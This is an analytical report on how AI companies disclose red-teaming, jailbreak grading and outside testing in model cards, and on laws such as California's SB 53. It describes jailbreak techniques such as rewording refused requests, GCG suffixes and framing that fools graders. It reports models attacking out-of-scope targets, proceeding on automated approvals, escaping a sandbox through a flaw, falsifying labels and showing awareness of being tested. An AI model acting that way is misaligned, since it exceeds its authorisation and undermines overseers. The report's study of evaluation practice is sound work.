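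Anthropic has built uplift into its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 ("Informational") to 4 ("Critical"). A jailbreak earns points for how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. If it adds no capability, it scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

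This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but is less suitable for measuring how well a safeguard works. A disguised request that gets public information past a filter may work equally well for information that isn't public. The number of serious jailbreaks could also fall from one model to the next just because other tools had become as capable. That is another reason to publish the counts at every severity level, including 0.

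Policy changes can have the same effect. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which the security expert Katie Moussouris describes tests of Fable. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". Moussouris called this "the model working as intended", because fixing code is what defenders do, although getting help by rewording a refused request looks like a jailbreak. Anthropic has since decided that Fable 5.1 should allow people to look for flaws in source code. A transcript that might have counted against Fable 5 could therefore be a correct response from Fable 5.1, even though the attacker received the same help.

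### The arithmetic of a bad grader

Suppose that attacks really succeed at a rate *t*. The grader catches a share *s* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures. The reported success rate is then

*s*·*t* + *f*·(1 − *t*).

If *t* is 2 per cent, *s* is 80 per cent and *f* is 1 per cent, real successes contribute 1.6 percentage points to the reported rate and false alarms contribute 0.98, for a total of about 2.6 per cent. That is close to the true rate of 2 per cent, but nearly two in five of the reported successes are false alarms.

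False alarms matter more as models improve. If a model's true rate fell fivefold, from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the rate reported with the same grader would fall only from 1.4 to 1.1 per cent. False alarms also accumulate as the attacker makes more attempts. If each failed attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a model that nobody can break would appear to break within 100 attempts 63 per cent of the time. This could distort OpenAI's multi-turn curve for Astra at high budgets, because a single unsafe answer counts as a failure. OpenAI could prevent this by having people check the apparent successes, but it doesn't mention such a check in its description of the test.

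Missed harmful answers lower the reported success rate, and can distort it far more than false alarms do. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated graders with the majority verdicts of people on 596 model answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97 per cent of the harmful answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models, prompted to act as graders, caught between 6 and 65 per cent. If a company used the worst of these, with a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, and attacks really succeeded 20 per cent of the time, it would report a success rate of 1.6 per cent.

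A reported success rate can also be close to the true one when most of the attacks counted as successes actually failed. Wan and colleagues attacked two older Meta models with 520 harmful requests each, using GCG, an attack that adds a string of computer-optimised characters to the request. One researcher labelled all 1,040 responses and found 48 successes, a rate of 4.6 per cent. OpenAI's Moderation tool, one of eight automated graders that scored the same responses, missed 35 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 45 others, so in the formula *s* was 27 per cent and *f* was 4.5 per cent. Its verdicts gave a success rate of 5.6 per cent, close to the researcher's figure, even though more than three quarters of the attacks it counted as successes had failed.

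### Can models grade harmful answers reliably?

The choice of grader matters most when the cases are close. In an experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight graders judged the same 918 responses to be failed attacks and the same 10 to be successful. They split on the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 real successes. Depending on the grader, the reported success rate across the two models ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. For one grader that scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3 per cent.

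Using the same grader to score two models doesn't cancel out such errors if the grader makes different errors on each. The human labels showed almost no difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3 (4.2 and 5.0 per cent), but the Moderation tool made Llama-3 look more than twice as vulnerable. Most of its false alarms on Llama-3 were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons when explaining what the model wouldn't do. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look worse, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama-3, though that gap could be chance once the analysis allows for the number of comparisons. The choice of grader mattered less when the difference was very large. All eight graders scored GCG far below an attack that disables refusal inside the model.

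The human labels also have limits, since they came from one person and a different definition of harm would have changed some of them. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people independently labelled the same answers and agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether the model had complied. An automated grader matched their consensus on 94.8 per cent of 97 answers, and all five of its errors overstated the attacker's success. A company could therefore treat a score from such a grader as an upper estimate of the attack success rate.

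Percentage agreement can be misleading when successes are rare. If 2 per cent of attacks succeed, a grader that marks every attack as a failure agrees with people 98 per cent of the time but catches none of the successes. Researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *MultiBreak* (2026) gives both figures for the grader Llama Guard on multi-turn jailbreaks. Llama Guard agreed with people on 93 per cent of answers from Llama 3.1-8B, with a kappa of 0.83, but on 77 per cent of answers from DeepSeek-7B, with a kappa of only 0.15. A company that validates its grader on one model can't assume that the result holds for another.

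An attacker, or a model trained against a grader, may also produce answers that fool the grader. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* tested this by adding harmless framing around harmful answers without changing the harmful text. Between 57 and 100 per cent of the verdicts flipped, depending on the chat model and the framing. A single sentence of refusal at the start was often enough to flip a verdict. Two people checked 80 of the flipped answers and found the harmful content intact in every one. This matters for Fable 5.1 because it sometimes refuses the explicit request and then gives related details. Anthropic's grading catches at least some of those cases.

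Most of these experiments used small or older models, both as targets and as graders. The graders that frontier companies use in 2026 could be far better. The companies could test this by comparing their graders with human experts on a sample of their own red-team transcripts.

### What companies disclose about their graders

OpenAI has sometimes published this kind of evidence, but not for jailbreaks.

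| Test | Grading model | Agreement with people | Grading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, jailbreaks | Unnamed "autograder" | Not given | Criterion only |
| o3 and o4-mini, fairness | GPT-4o | "Consistent", without a figure | Criterion only |
| GPT-5, jailbreaks | Unnamed | Not given | Criterion only |
| GPT-5, factual errors in ChatGPT conversations | Unnamed | 75% | Criterion only |
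| GPT-5, factual errors on public benchmarks | o3 | Not given | Full prompts |
| Astra, multi-turn jailbreaks | Unnamed | Not given | Criterion only |

The 75 per cent figure is not especially high, but OpenAI explained it. Its staff examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to spot more factual errors than the people did. Readers can decide whether that justifies relying on the grader. OpenAI gives no comparable information about the jailbreak scores in the same card.

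Developers have said little about why they withhold the rubrics for attacks. The closest explanation in OpenAI's GPT-5 card is about defences. OpenAI leaves some of its protections against prompt injection undescribed "due to the adversarial nature of prompt injections". The same concern could apply to graders. If a company uses one model both to score tests and to screen live conversations, details of what that model misses would help attackers. A biology rubric may be dangerous in itself, because listing what a correct answer must contain gives away part of the answer. Published rubrics could also end up in training data, and future models might then learn to satisfy the grader without becoming safer.

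These are good reasons to keep some rubrics private, particularly in biology. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the share of real successes the grader caught, its false alarm rate, or the score at which an answer counted as unsafe. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a grader misses 10 per cent of successes if the company doesn't say which ones. Anthropic has published its draft severity scale and invited criticism, even though attackers can see from it what the company considers most serious. The scale doesn't include error rates for the graders that apply it, so readers can dispute Anthropic's definition of a serious jailbreak but can't tell how often a grader would recognise one.

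## Who outside the company tested the model, and on what terms?

A company that designs, runs and grades its own test can make the same mistake at every stage. Outside testers bring their own methods and graders, but what they can find depends on what the company lets them do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their assessments less rigorous. Besides the facts that any red-team result needs, readers should know whether the testers could see the model's reasoning, who paid them, and who decided what to publish.

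### Who the testers are

Government institutes can rank models from rival companies on the same tests, which a company that tests only its own models can't do. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 68.6 and Opus 4.7 at 48.6. The institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it needs their cooperation to get access to a model before release.

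Non-profit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio specialise in testing for particular dangers. Companies also hire commercial contractors, such as Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Contractors can work quickly and get to know a company's systems, but they may want to be hired again.

Bounty participants get paid only if they break something. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), an online digest, reports that OpenAI offered a $25,000 biology bounty alongside GPT-5.5. A bounty can attract people the company would never have thought to hire, but the size of the prize limits how hard they try. An expert who sees a 5 per cent chance of winning $25,000, and whose time is worth $100 an hour, has a financial reason to spend about 12 hours on it, while someone who wants to build a weapon might spend months.

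### What OpenAI discloses about Astra's testers

The Astra card has more detail on outside testing than most, but the detail is uneven.

| Tester | Version | Safeguards | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Not given | Not given | "Limited", without a figure |
| Apollo Research | "Near-final, representative" | Not given | Three days |
| SecureBio | Pre-release versions, including one without biology refusals | Off for tests of ability, on for tests of refusal | Not given |
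| Irregular, a security company | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Gray Swan | Pre-release version | On | Not given |
| Four unnamed red-teaming organisations | Not given | On | Not given |

None of these passages gives the testers' payment or their right to publish.

Gaps in the disclosed terms of a test can change what its result means. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That score could understate what someone who stole the model and ran it without safeguards could do, if Irregular tested it with safeguards on, or overstate what an ordinary customer could do, if they were off.

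SecureBio's results allow a rough check on OpenAI's, because both ran SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test. OpenAI reports that Astra answered 55.8 per cent of the questions correctly, or 63.1 per cent if refusals count as correct. This means Astra refused about 7 per cent of the questions and answered about 60 per cent of the rest correctly. SecureBio, which left out refusals, measured 57.8 per cent. With only 322 questions, chance could easily explain the difference, so SecureBio's result supports OpenAI's.

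**The UK institute** has two sections in the card. One covers its simulated hacking exercises, in which Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra often asked the user for permission, and sometimes carried on after receiving only automated messages. The institute could read the model's raw reasoning, which showed that in some cases Astra had recognised the messages as automated and gone ahead anyway. From its actions alone, this could have been an honest misunderstanding.

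The other section is about whether people could detect misbehaviour by monitoring Astra's reasoning. The institute found that Astra could do much harder mathematics than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing any reasoning down, which would leave a monitor less to read. It also found that the ordinary customer interface sometimes failed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80 per cent missing on long simulated hacking tasks. But the institute ran out of time to test monitoring on agents, and it makes no claim about whether Astra can evade monitors in practice. Neither section reports an attempt to jailbreak Astra's safeguards, so the institute's involvement doesn't show that it checked them.

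**Apollo Research** had three days to test the model, and on two of them it could run large numbers of tests with the model's reasoning visible. In that time it ran its data-labelling task 30,000 times, looking for falsified labels. Software can count false labels quickly, but working out why a model falsified them takes longer. At five minutes each, reading every transcript would take 2,500 hours. When a card reports a very large number of runs in a very short testing period, the number of runs is weak evidence of how closely anybody looked at them.

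Apollo also had limited access to the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared Sol's falsification rate with Astra's, but it couldn't see Sol's reasoning, so it used GPT-5.5 to compare how often the models' reasoning showed suspicion of being tested. At the same reasoning effort, this happened in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples and 27.7 per cent of GPT-5.5's. As a result, readers don't know whether Astra falsified less data than Sol partly because it was more suspicious. OpenAI could have helped answer that by showing Apollo the reasoning of Sol, which it had already released.

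**The four red-teaming organisations** are the only outsiders in the card whose task was specifically to find jailbreaks. OpenAI explains their access quite well. They attacked the model through an interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users can't see. OpenAI doesn't name the organisations or say how many people took part, how long they worked, or how many attempts they made.

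The system card reports that the outside testers found no jailbreak that met its criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour, and OpenAI then checked how much it weakened the model's abilities. A jailbreak that made the model much less capable might therefore not have counted.

OpenAI's internal red team did find new jailbreaks that got help with developing attacks. It had more access than the outsiders, because much of its work used the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. It also had more computing power, and one part of its automated work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) just to run the model under attack. The internal team may also have used a lower bar for success, and OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreaks it found before the outsiders started. But if the extra access and computing power made the difference, the outsiders'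 failure to find such jailbreaks would mainly reflect their limited resources.

### Google's headings and Anthropic's partners

Google makes outside testing easy to find in its October report on Gemini 4 Argon. The heading "Independent External Safety Testing" appears over a general section on page 19 and again under each of three misuse risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (p. 30), cybersecurity (p. 38) and harmful manipulation (p. 52). Google lists "Working with Other Third Parties" separately, which is useful because a firm that helps a company build its own test isn't an independent check on the result.

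Each of the three risk-specific sections is about a page long, enough for a summary or a short statement from the tester but not a full report. All three are part of Google's assessment of the risks from the model's abilities. The chapter on misuse safeguards, which covers jailbreaks, has no heading for outside testing. Outsiders may well have attacked those safeguards, but a reader who checked only the sections called "Independent External Safety Testing" would not see that chapter.

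The structure is still more open than Google was in April 2025. When Fortune (2025) asked whether Google had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK or US government institute, the company's statement didn't address the question. Google had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models.

Anthropic released its latest card with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Section 2.3.6 covers a METR report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review. As in Google's report, this outside work is part of the assessment of dangerous abilities, while safeguards are in section 4.

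METR's contribution is easier to find in a separate section than it was in the summary of the June card. In that summary, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing of Mythos 5 "was consistent with" its own conclusion about automated AI research. That phrase could describe a long investigation that confirmed Anthropic's view or a brief one that could not have detected an error.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) also links to an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which METR published on its own website four days before the release. It lets readers see METR's reasoning in its own words, but it doesn't test whether attackers can break Fable's safeguards.

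Anthropic's September card reports that an outside "partner" saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. It deserves credit for reporting the incident, but the card's summary doesn't name the partner, so readers can't ask whether the people who saw it agree with the rating.

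Of the three companies' latest reports, OpenAI's shows most clearly how a tester's limited access affected a particular result. Google's has the clearest layout, and Anthropic's is the only one for which a tester's own assessment of the company appeared in the same week. OpenAI described all the outside work on Astra in the third person, including the testers' caveats. Those caveats are frank enough to suggest that the testers had some say in the wording, but OpenAI doesn't say there whether they did.

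### From "not included in this report" to two sections

In December 2024, OpenAI mentioned government testing of its o1 model in a single sentence. The US and UK institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model", but the results were "not included in this report" (OpenAI, 2024). The card didn't disclose what the institutes had tested for, what they had found, or which version they had used. The same card promised detailed results from OpenAI's own external red-teaming campaign, so the omission was specific to the governments' tests.

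OpenAI's Astra card covers the UK institute's testing much better. It includes numbers, describes the simulations, and reports findings that make the model look bad. It also includes the institute's warning that it tested only a narrow range of undesirable behaviour. The card has no corresponding section on tests by the US institute, though such tests may still have taken place.

An institute can also publish a result but lack the access to check whether the company's fix works. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert red-teaming. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But the institute could not verify how well the final configuration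 worked.

The six-hour figure is more informative than most totals of testing time because it measures how long a skilled team took to find a universal jailbreak. The missing retest matters because, when experts needed only six hours the first time, even one more day of attacks on the repaired system would have shown whether the fix had made their job much harder.

### Why a tester's own report matters

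A company's summary of outside work can be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The next day, it corrected its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have welfare, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Anthropic deserves credit for the quick correction, which was possible because Eleos had written its own report to check the summary against. Nobody can check a summary of the work of the four unnamed organisations that attacked Astra in this way unless those organisations also publish reports.

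*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers typically give outsiders access to non-public information under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can have substantial influence over an assessment's timing, its scope and whether it gets published. Readers who rely on public information therefore can't easily find out whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. References to "a partner" or "four private red-teaming organizations" make this even harder, because readers don't know whom to ask.

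A report published by the tester isn't necessarily reliable. The tester can use a poor grader or exaggerate a finding to attract attention, and the company may have context that the tester lacks. That is a good reason to publish both accounts, so readers can see where they disagree.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's practice

AEF-1 is a standard for outside assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. SecureBio is a member and helped to develop it. In its published principles, SecureBio explains how it applies the standard in five areas:

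| Area | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access | Tests versions as close as possible to the released one, and requests versions without safety filters or safety training |
| Conflicts of interest | Asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money in other cases, and discloses which; never accepts funding that depends on the results |
| Control of the analysis | Chooses its own methods and controls its public reports |
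| Openness | Discloses the tests, settings, results, model versions and period of access |
| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property |

If SecureBio thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions, which most readers will want to know and which places little burden on the developer.

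SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 by publishing its own report alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Its principles require those reports to include when SecureBio had access to the model and whether it received funding. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra includes neither.

SecureBio also limits what companies learn from its tests. It keeps some tasks private and regularly compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the tasks it shares. If a model did much better on the shared tasks, those tasks might have been in its training data. SecureBio bars companies from training on any of the tasks and gives them only overall statistics, so they can't work on the particular questions their model got wrong.

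By contrast, OpenAI asked the four red-teaming organisations to submit their attacks so that it could reproduce them and fix the weaknesses they exposed. A company needs to see an attack to fix the weakness behind it, but an attack it has used in training is no longer a good test. A tester who both helps fix a model and tests how safe it is should share some attacks and hold others back for the next round.

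The main weakness of AEF-1 is that testers developed it themselves, and SecureBio's statement is a self-assessment of its compliance. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Without similar oversight, a company could choose a less demanding tester and still describe the work as independent.

### Independence against confidentiality, security and speed

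Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information from the public. A full report on a jailbreak could help attackers, and details of a model's training could help competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept this, so they think transparency alone won't create justified trust. They want auditors to examine the confidential material, publish their conclusions in a redacted report, and give the full report to company boards and sometimes regulators.

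The paper defines four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. The first level matches the best of current practice. The second, which the paper sets as the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to non-public information and a broader look at the company as a whole. The top two aren't yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo, which would probably get more work if companies took this advice. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but the basic idea is not radical, since financial auditors and product-testing laboratories already handle confidential information on similar terms.

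Anthropic has tried a smaller version of this. It redacted parts of its risk analysis of Mythos Preview and said it would show some outside reviewers the hidden text and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a good solution for text that really is sensitive, as long as the reviewers can publish their answer.

The security argument is strongest before release, when outsiders may be handling a very capable model with its safeguards off. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an earlier incident involving the UK institute's tests. A human rejected the code involved, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment.

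Anthropic then kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing. eWeek asks why, since the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 even when Anthropic had restricted that model to selected US organisations. The case shows how weak a government tester's position can be when a company decides whether to grant access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

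Such incidents justify strict rules about where a test runs and what the model can reach, but not company control over the conclusions. A tester can work on the company's own isolated computers, with staff watching, and still be free to publish a finding that the safeguards failed. Informal pressure is a harder problem, because a tester who embarrasses a company may worry about being left out of future tests. The risk is greatest for small organisations that depend on a few developers for both access and income.

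Three days is very short for a test of strategic deception, as Apollo acknowledged when it declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence. Delaying a release does harm, especially when customers would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, but the need for speed is a weaker objection to longer testing than it first appears.

Testing can also continue after release without delaying the launch. The UK institute was still running follow-up experiments on Astra when OpenAI published the card. OpenAI updated the card several times in September, correcting health scores, revising its account of the alignment tests and adding new products. None of the change log's entries up to 29 September covers results from the institute's follow-up.

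## Are the reports published on time, and does any law require them?

On 21 May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI among them. Their most definite promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit in early 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangers a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including only ten of the 16 original signatories.

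The promises about individual models were looser. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies affirmed that they would follow current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming and public reporting of each model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. They did not promise to publish the red-teaming results, and they set no deadline for reporting on a new model.

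They also promised public transparency about how they assess and manage risks, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides what is disproportionate, so it can withhold a lot without clearly breaking its word. The companies also committed to explaining "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company that used no outside testers could keep that promise by saying so.

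Earlier promises, also voluntary, were more specific. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, told the White House that they would publish a report on every significant new model and include the results of adversarial testing. When the Seoul text came out, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the text would help lay the foundation for national laws.

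### Four disputed releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the six-page card in mid-April, three weeks after the release.

*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, calling the card "meager". It lacked important results, such as those of attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. Bankston thought that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have been holding back the results until the model was available to everyone. Releasing the model before finishing the tests would be a failure of safety and not only of disclosure, but readers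 of the card could not tell which had happened.

Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments. It said that a detailed technical report would follow with the final version of the model, which it was still calling a "preview", and that it would publish a fuller safety report once per "model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out specialised versions of a model, which can behave very differently from the original.

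Google did later publish the technical report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, directs readers to it. The dispute continued on 29 August, when the campaign group PauseAI released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

The Seoul text sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it had technically complied. The "preview" label is a weaker defence. Google was already making the model widely available to American college students, and a safety report comes too late to help people decide whether to rely on a model they have been using for three weeks.

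OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks, but Kahn and Nolan point out that the company was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o and found some risks, all below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

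OpenAI's argument makes some sense for dangerous capabilities. If o3 can't help someone build a weapon, a weaker model probably can't either. The argument makes much less sense for red-teaming, because a less capable model can be easier to jailbreak or hijack with a malicious web page. OpenAI did not follow up with a system card. In May 2025, it opened a web page of safety scores that included GPT-4.1, but readers can learn little from those scores about who attacked the model or how hard they tried.

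xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. When researchers at rival companies complained that it had no system card, Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not public. The card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release, but that is the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have existed.

The Grok 4 card has about seven pages of text. xAI put thousands of harmful requests to the model in six languages, with and without jailbreaks, and used another model to judge whether it had refused. The share of requests that the version for software developers answered was 0.00 when the jailbreak was in the user's message and 0.01 when it was in the system prompt. These figures are rounded to two decimal places, so 0.00 could be anything below half a per cent, or up to 24 harmful answers in 5,000 requests. xAI doesn't identify the jailbreaks.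 It also cites "third-party testing" of Grok's hacking skills without naming the third party.

The card was thin, but it included some jailbreak figures, which Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Later Grok cards have been fuller. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in May, but in July its page of full safety reports listed only one, for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the larger model that one would most expect to have a full report, had not been released by then. Southern (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, wrote on 16 July that Google had missed its own target for releasing it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list that runs to November 2026, has no entry for it.

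The Flash card's main problem is that it contains so little. It is seven pages long, and for nine topics, including the model's known limitations and Google's safety policies, it refers readers to the card for an older model. Google did not run a full set of dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash. It had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged that Flash was not meaningfully more capable in the relevant areas, and concluded that Flash was also "unlikely" to reach any of Google's danger thresholds. Google did run extra hacking tests on Flash, because earlier Gemini 3 models had come close enough to the hacking threshold to trigger an alert.

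As with GPT-4.1, this reasoning works better for capabilities than for safeguards. Google describes its human red-teaming in one paragraph, without figures. Specialists from outside the development team did the testing and found "no egregious concerns". Google doesn't say how many specialists there were, how long they worked or what would have counted as egregious.

Even the automated results are hard to interpret. Google reports a change of −3.9 per cent in "text to text safety" from the previous model. It introduces such figures as changes in performance, which would make this one a decline, but it also says the new model is safer, so the figure is presumably a fall in the rate of unsafe answers. Google uses colour to mark which changes are improvements, but the card describes the colours in two different ways.

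Late cards seem to have become less common since 2025. In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each company has a card dated that week.

### Why page counts are a poor guide

As of mid-2026, the Claude Fable 5 card was 319 pages long, the GPT-5.6 card was 77 and the Gemini 3 report was 26. Length alone is not a reliable measure of openness.

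| Document | Date | Pages | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first model card | April 2025 | 6 | The later technical report |
| Grok 4 model card | August 2025 | About 7 | References |
| Gemini 3 Pro safety report | November 2025 | 26 | A separate model card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash model card | May 2026 | 7 | Two older cards on which it relies |
| Claude Fable 5 system card | June 2026 | 319 | |
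| GPT-5.6 system card | Mid-2026 | 77 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon safety report | October 2026 | More than 90 | A separate model card |

The counts are not directly comparable because Anthropic and OpenAI put most of what they disclose into one card, while Google divides its disclosures between a model card and a safety report. Counting Google's two documents together would be fairer, but it still wouldn't show how much of the material concerns red-teaming.

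The contents pages of Google's Gemini 4 Argon report show how small that share can be. The section on adversarial robustness is about four pages long. The chapter on loss of control, which includes the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes, runs from page 63 to at least page 92. Making that chapter longer would not necessarily tell readers more about jailbreaks.

A good description of a red-team test can be short, because some of the most useful facts are single numbers. The two jailbreak tests in OpenAI's Astra card take up two pages, and the facts OpenAI left out, such as the number of turns per attempt and who or what graded the attempts, would fit in a few more lines.

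Length also has a cost. Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and the documents that came with them. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which would take roughly two hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reader who got through all 22 would still struggle to compare the models, because companies often test different things or run the same benchmark under different conditions. (Campsie and colleagues responded by trying to fit the most useful findings for each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card.)

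A very short card is still a bad sign, because seven pages that have to cover everything from training data to child safety are unlikely to include a proper account of an attack. Beyond some modest length, though, page count is almost no guide to whether a card includes one.

### What Google changed in October 2026

The Gemini 4 Argon report has a chapter on misuse safeguards and sections on outside testing, which is a clear break with Google's earlier practice. The 3.5 Flash card, published five months earlier, had only one paragraph on human red-teaming.

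*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September and said that it was "rolling out soon". The next day, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google was giving it first to a selected group of cyber defenders. Google's list dates the model card to 13 October, 13 days after the announcement and the same day as the company's post about its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

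The thirteen-day delay was shorter than the three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and far fewer people had access in the meantime. Vetted defenders are unlikely to misuse a model and have good reason to want it early. But as Kovacs's headline indicates, they got it without the usual guardrails, so an outsider might reasonably have wanted to read about its dangers before they began using it. Whether a company may wait in such a case is now partly a legal question.

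### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law to require reports of this kind. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the most duties. METR quotes the central requirement, that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The Seoul promise is therefore now a legal duty for the biggest companies, which break the law if they ignore their own frameworks.

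The law also requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information can serve as the report.

These duties are narrow because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Help with a biological weapon would qualify, but an email that tricks an agent into sending a stranger the user's passwords normally would not. A company could therefore leave most of its prompt injection results out of the report and still comply.

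The content of a report also depends on the company's own framework, because the law requires the assessments that the framework calls for. Two companies can therefore obey the same law and cover different risks. Kahn and Nolan write that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, while METR lists harmful manipulation among the dangers in Google's framework.

The law never mentions red-teaming, and its requirement to disclose "the extent to which" outsiders took part is easy to meet. OpenAI's single sentence about government testing of o1, which gave no results, might come close to meeting it. A company can also redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is an improvement on most earlier cards,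 which left material out without saying so.

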